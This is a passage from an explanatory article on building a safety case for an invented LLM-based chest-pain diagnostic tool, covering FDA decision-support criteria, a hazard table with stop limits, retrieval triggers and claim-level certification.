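2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

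Software that lists possible diagnoses for a doctor to review can meet all four criteria. If it names only one diagnosis because the others are highly improbable, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, as long as the software meets the other criteria.

A tool for the woman with chest pain would probably be a device. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses ECG reports and heart enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks, partly because it supports urgent decisions. A doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. But at a March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials said that software for acute care can still meet all four criteria if the doctor has enough time. They also confirmed that a tool built on a large language model can meet the fourth criterion.

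Some of the FDA's advice on the fourth criterion would be useful in a safety case, although the guidance does not require one and meeting the four criteria does not show that software is safe. The FDA recommends that developers describe how they tested the software, identify the sources behind a recommendation and tell the doctor when information about the patient is missing. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Doctors may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software didn't prompt them.

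### An invented tool and its hazards

Suppose an emergency department wants a tool for adults with chest pain or breathlessness who do not need immediate treatment. After examining the patient, the doctor writes a note, and the tool runs a model on it ten times, producing a ranked list of diagnoses each time. If at least eight lists have the same diagnosis first, the tool shows that diagnosis and the others listed. Otherwise it flags the case, searches a library of guidelines and runs the model ten more times with the passages it found. The doctor makes the final diagnosis.

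The hospital might claim that doctors who use the tool make fewer diagnostic errors than doctors who don't, and that they don't miss more heart attacks or clots or treat urgent patients more slowly. Retrieval alone could not support this claim. In the earlier invented example with few stable errors, retrieving for the 300 flagged cases still left 175 of the 1,000 answers wrong. The safety case would have to explain how doctors would catch such errors.

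The table lists six hazards, with invented limits in the last column. A tool that exceeds any of these limits in testing should not go into use at all.

| Hazard | Control | Measurement | Stop using the tool if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run gives the same wrong diagnosis, so the tool raises no flag | Run another company's model on every case, and have the doctor consider a clot and a heart attack whatever the runs show | Follow up unflagged patients whose lists did not include a clot | More than 1.8% had a clot |
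| The search returns nothing relevant | Filter out irrelevant passages; if none remain, keep the first answer and report the failed search | Clinicians rate the passages from a sample of searches | Fewer than half of the searches found a relevant passage |
| A passage overturns a correct diagnosis | Show the diagnoses from before and after retrieval, with the passage behind the change | Count repaired and broken answers, and rerun the cases without retrieval as a control | More than a third of the changed answers were broken |
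| The runs agree after retrieval because they all read the same wrong passage | Give half of the new runs passages from a second library, and keep the flag unless both halves agree | Plant misleading passages in test cases | The flag disappears from a wrong diagnosis in more than 5% of tests |
| The missing fact is about the patient | Ask a fixed set of questions, such as whether the patient had a recent operation, before searching | Delete an important fact from complete test cases | The tool asks for the fact in fewer than 90% of tests |
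| Urgent care waits for a search | Show the first list immediately, and never hold up a test or treatment for the tool | Compare times to the first ECG and treatment with and without the tool, and review every delay | Any patient's urgent care waited for the tool |

A hospital would need a reason for each limit. The 1.8% limit is the testing threshold for pulmonary embolism. If the tool never mentioned a clot for a group of patients and more than 1.8% of them had one, doctors should have been testing that group. The hospital could be 95% confident that the rate of clots was below 1.8% if it followed 165 such patients and found none, or about 260 and found one. It would have to contact the patients some weeks later, since those who never had a scan may have an undiagnosed clot.

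Automation bias makes this hazard worse. A doctor who would have ordered a D-dimer might skip it because the tool raised no flag. The screen should not present agreement between runs as a sign that the diagnosis is safe. A second model should help if the two models seldom share stable errors, as Tan and colleagues found on trivia and science questions.

The acceptable share of failed searches depends on how much relevant passages help. Suppose half of the flagged answers are wrong. A relevant passage corrects 40% of those, an irrelevant one corrects none, and either kind makes 10% of the right answers wrong. If making a right answer wrong does twice as much harm as correcting a wrong one prevents, the benefits of retrieval equal its harms when half of the searches find a relevant passage. The search that Kim and colleagues tested would have exceeded that threshold, since it found at least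 one essential fact for 69% of the questions.

Under the same weighting, where a broken answer counts double, retrieval does net harm once more than a third of the changed answers are broken. In the invented example, 15 of the 75 changed answers were broken, or 20%. With so few changes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 30%, so 300 flagged cases would be barely enough to show that the tool was within that limit.

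Current models might well fail the test for missing patient facts. Even after training, ConfiDx usually failed to explain what was missing from a note. A fixed set of questions is less flexible than questions a model writes for each patient, but the hospital can check in advance that the fixed set covers the most dangerous conditions.

The developer and the hospital would have to divide this work. In England, the developer would test the filter and the search under DCB0129, while the hospital would make sure under DCB0160 that no one waits for the tool. The hospital could first run the tool without showing anyone the results and compare its diagnoses with the final ones. This would test most of the controls without exposing patients to the tool's mistakes, but it would not test how doctors respond to the tool. The developer and the hospital would need to repeat the tests whenever the model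 or the library changed.

### Certifying an answer claim by claim

Another possible control is to check each claim in an answer against the retrieved passages. *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Kan, 2026) describes a system that does this. The system first uses templates to produce a few claims for each question. It then gives each passage three scores from 0 to 1 for how far it supports a claim, conflicts with it, or limits it to certain conditions. It calculates these scores from shared words and typical phrases. For each claim, it keeps the highest score of each kind.

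Fixed rules, which depend partly on the type of question, then determine whether the system states the claim, states it with conditions, reports a conflict or leaves the claim out. The system returns a full answer, a partial answer, a warning about conflicting evidence or no answer.

An answer about the woman might claim that recent surgery makes a clot more likely, that a normal D-dimer rules one out, and that she has pericarditis. A guideline could support the first claim directly. It could support the second only for patients whose chance of a clot is low enough, so the answer should include that condition. No guideline could establish the third, because it is a claim about one particular patient.

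Kan tested the system on 319 questions, mostly about medicines. According to the study's labels, all the important claims it stated were supported, whereas 8.8% were unsupported when it stated claims without selection. It also kept 99.7% of the usable claims. It chose the right kind of answer for 90.0% of questions, compared with 55.2% for a simpler version that used the same score thresholds for every type of question. But the simpler version also stated no unsupported important claims, so the extra rules mainly improved the choice between full, partial and conflicting answers.

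Much of that improvement may have come from patterns in the questions. A rule that used the type of question and none of the evidence chose the right kind of answer 89.3% of the time. The rule could not show which passage supported which claim, and Kan considers that ability the full system's main advantage. The full system's accuracy fell to 76.9% on 78 questions whose sources and evidence were not in the training set.

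The labels were also imperfect. Kan generated them automatically, and a separate human review of 100 items matched the labels on only 73. Every question in the main test called for an answer. A separate test included questions that should go unanswered, but it removed all the evidence, so it does not show whether the system can recognize passages that are on topic but insufficient. Kan acknowledges that the study does not establish clinical safety.

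In the invented tool, certification might catch a claim that no passage supports. But the system keeps the highest support score, so one wrong passage could be enough to certify a wrong claim if no other passage contradicted it. Certification also could not reveal the woman's knee operation. If the tool retrieved only after disagreement, certification would never run on an error that the model repeated consistently.

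### When the runs still disagree

Suppose that after retrieval, six runs on the woman's case put pulmonary embolism first, three acute coronary syndrome and one pericarditis. Searching the same library again would probably return the same passages. The tool should instead ask a question, recommend a test, refer the case to a clinician with more expertise or decline to name a diagnosis.

If the missing fact may already exist, it makes sense to ask for it first, since asking is quick. The tool should choose questions based on danger as well as uncertainty, so it should ask about recent operations even though most patients will say no and the answer reduces the entropy only slightly on average.

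If the answers don't settle the diagnosis, the tool can recommend a test whose result could change the woman's treatment, such as a CT scan of the lung arteries. The doctor still has to estimate her chance of having a clot before applying a testing threshold, because the share of runs that name a clot doesn't measure that chance. Under the FDA's third criterion, software may offer a ranked list of tests to consider but generally may not direct the doctor to order a particular one.

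The tool should refer a case to a specialist when the available facts and tests leave two dangerous diagnoses that need different treatments. The specialist should see all the competing diagnoses and any facts the tool could not find, since seeing only the most common diagnosis could bias the second opinion. The tool should also refer the case after a set number of questions, perhaps three, so that it doesn't keep asking while the patient gets worse.

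The tool should decline to name a leading diagnosis when the note contains too little information or the patient falls outside its stated use. It should still list any dangerous conditions that the doctor has not ruled out, because the doctor could take a blank screen as reassurance.

Some disagreements need none of these steps, because settling them would not change the treatment. Leaving them open means fewer questions and warnings for doctors, who may start to ignore them if there are too many.

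### Retrieving every time or only on a validated signal

The best argument for retrieving every time is that it can correct errors the model repeats in every run, which a trigger based on disagreement never flags. For example, if a guideline has changed since the model was trained, the runs may all agree on outdated advice. The signals that She and colleagues tested failed on the specialist questions where retrieval helped most. Retrieving by default also means that the software doesn't need ten runs to decide whether to search, and the hospital doesn't have to validate a trigger. Every diagnosis can come with sources for the doctor to check, which may help the software meet the FDA's fourth criterion.

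The argument for using a validated signal is strongest when the model already gets most diagnoses right, as GPT-5.4 did when conventional retrieval lowered its scores. Retrieving only when the signal appears would protect most of the correct diagnoses from irrelevant or misleading passages. Doctors would also have less to read, so they might pay more attention to the passages they did see.

However, the hospital would have to show that the signal predicts where retrieval helps, not just where the model is wrong. It could test this by silently running retrieval for every patient and comparing the model's diagnoses before and after retrieval with the final diagnoses. In the invented example, retrieval corrected 14 of the 700 unflagged answers and changed 28 from right to wrong. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.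 A comparison of 1,000 patients might therefore give only modest evidence that retrieving only for flagged answers was better than retrieving every time.

Until a hospital has that evidence, it could compromise by searching for every patient but giving the passages to the model only in flagged cases. In the other cases, the doctor would see the passages beside the model's original diagnosis. A passage could then help the doctor notice a stable error, but it could not change a correct diagnosis unless the doctor accepted what it said. However, a busy doctor might not read the passages, or might trust a misleading one.
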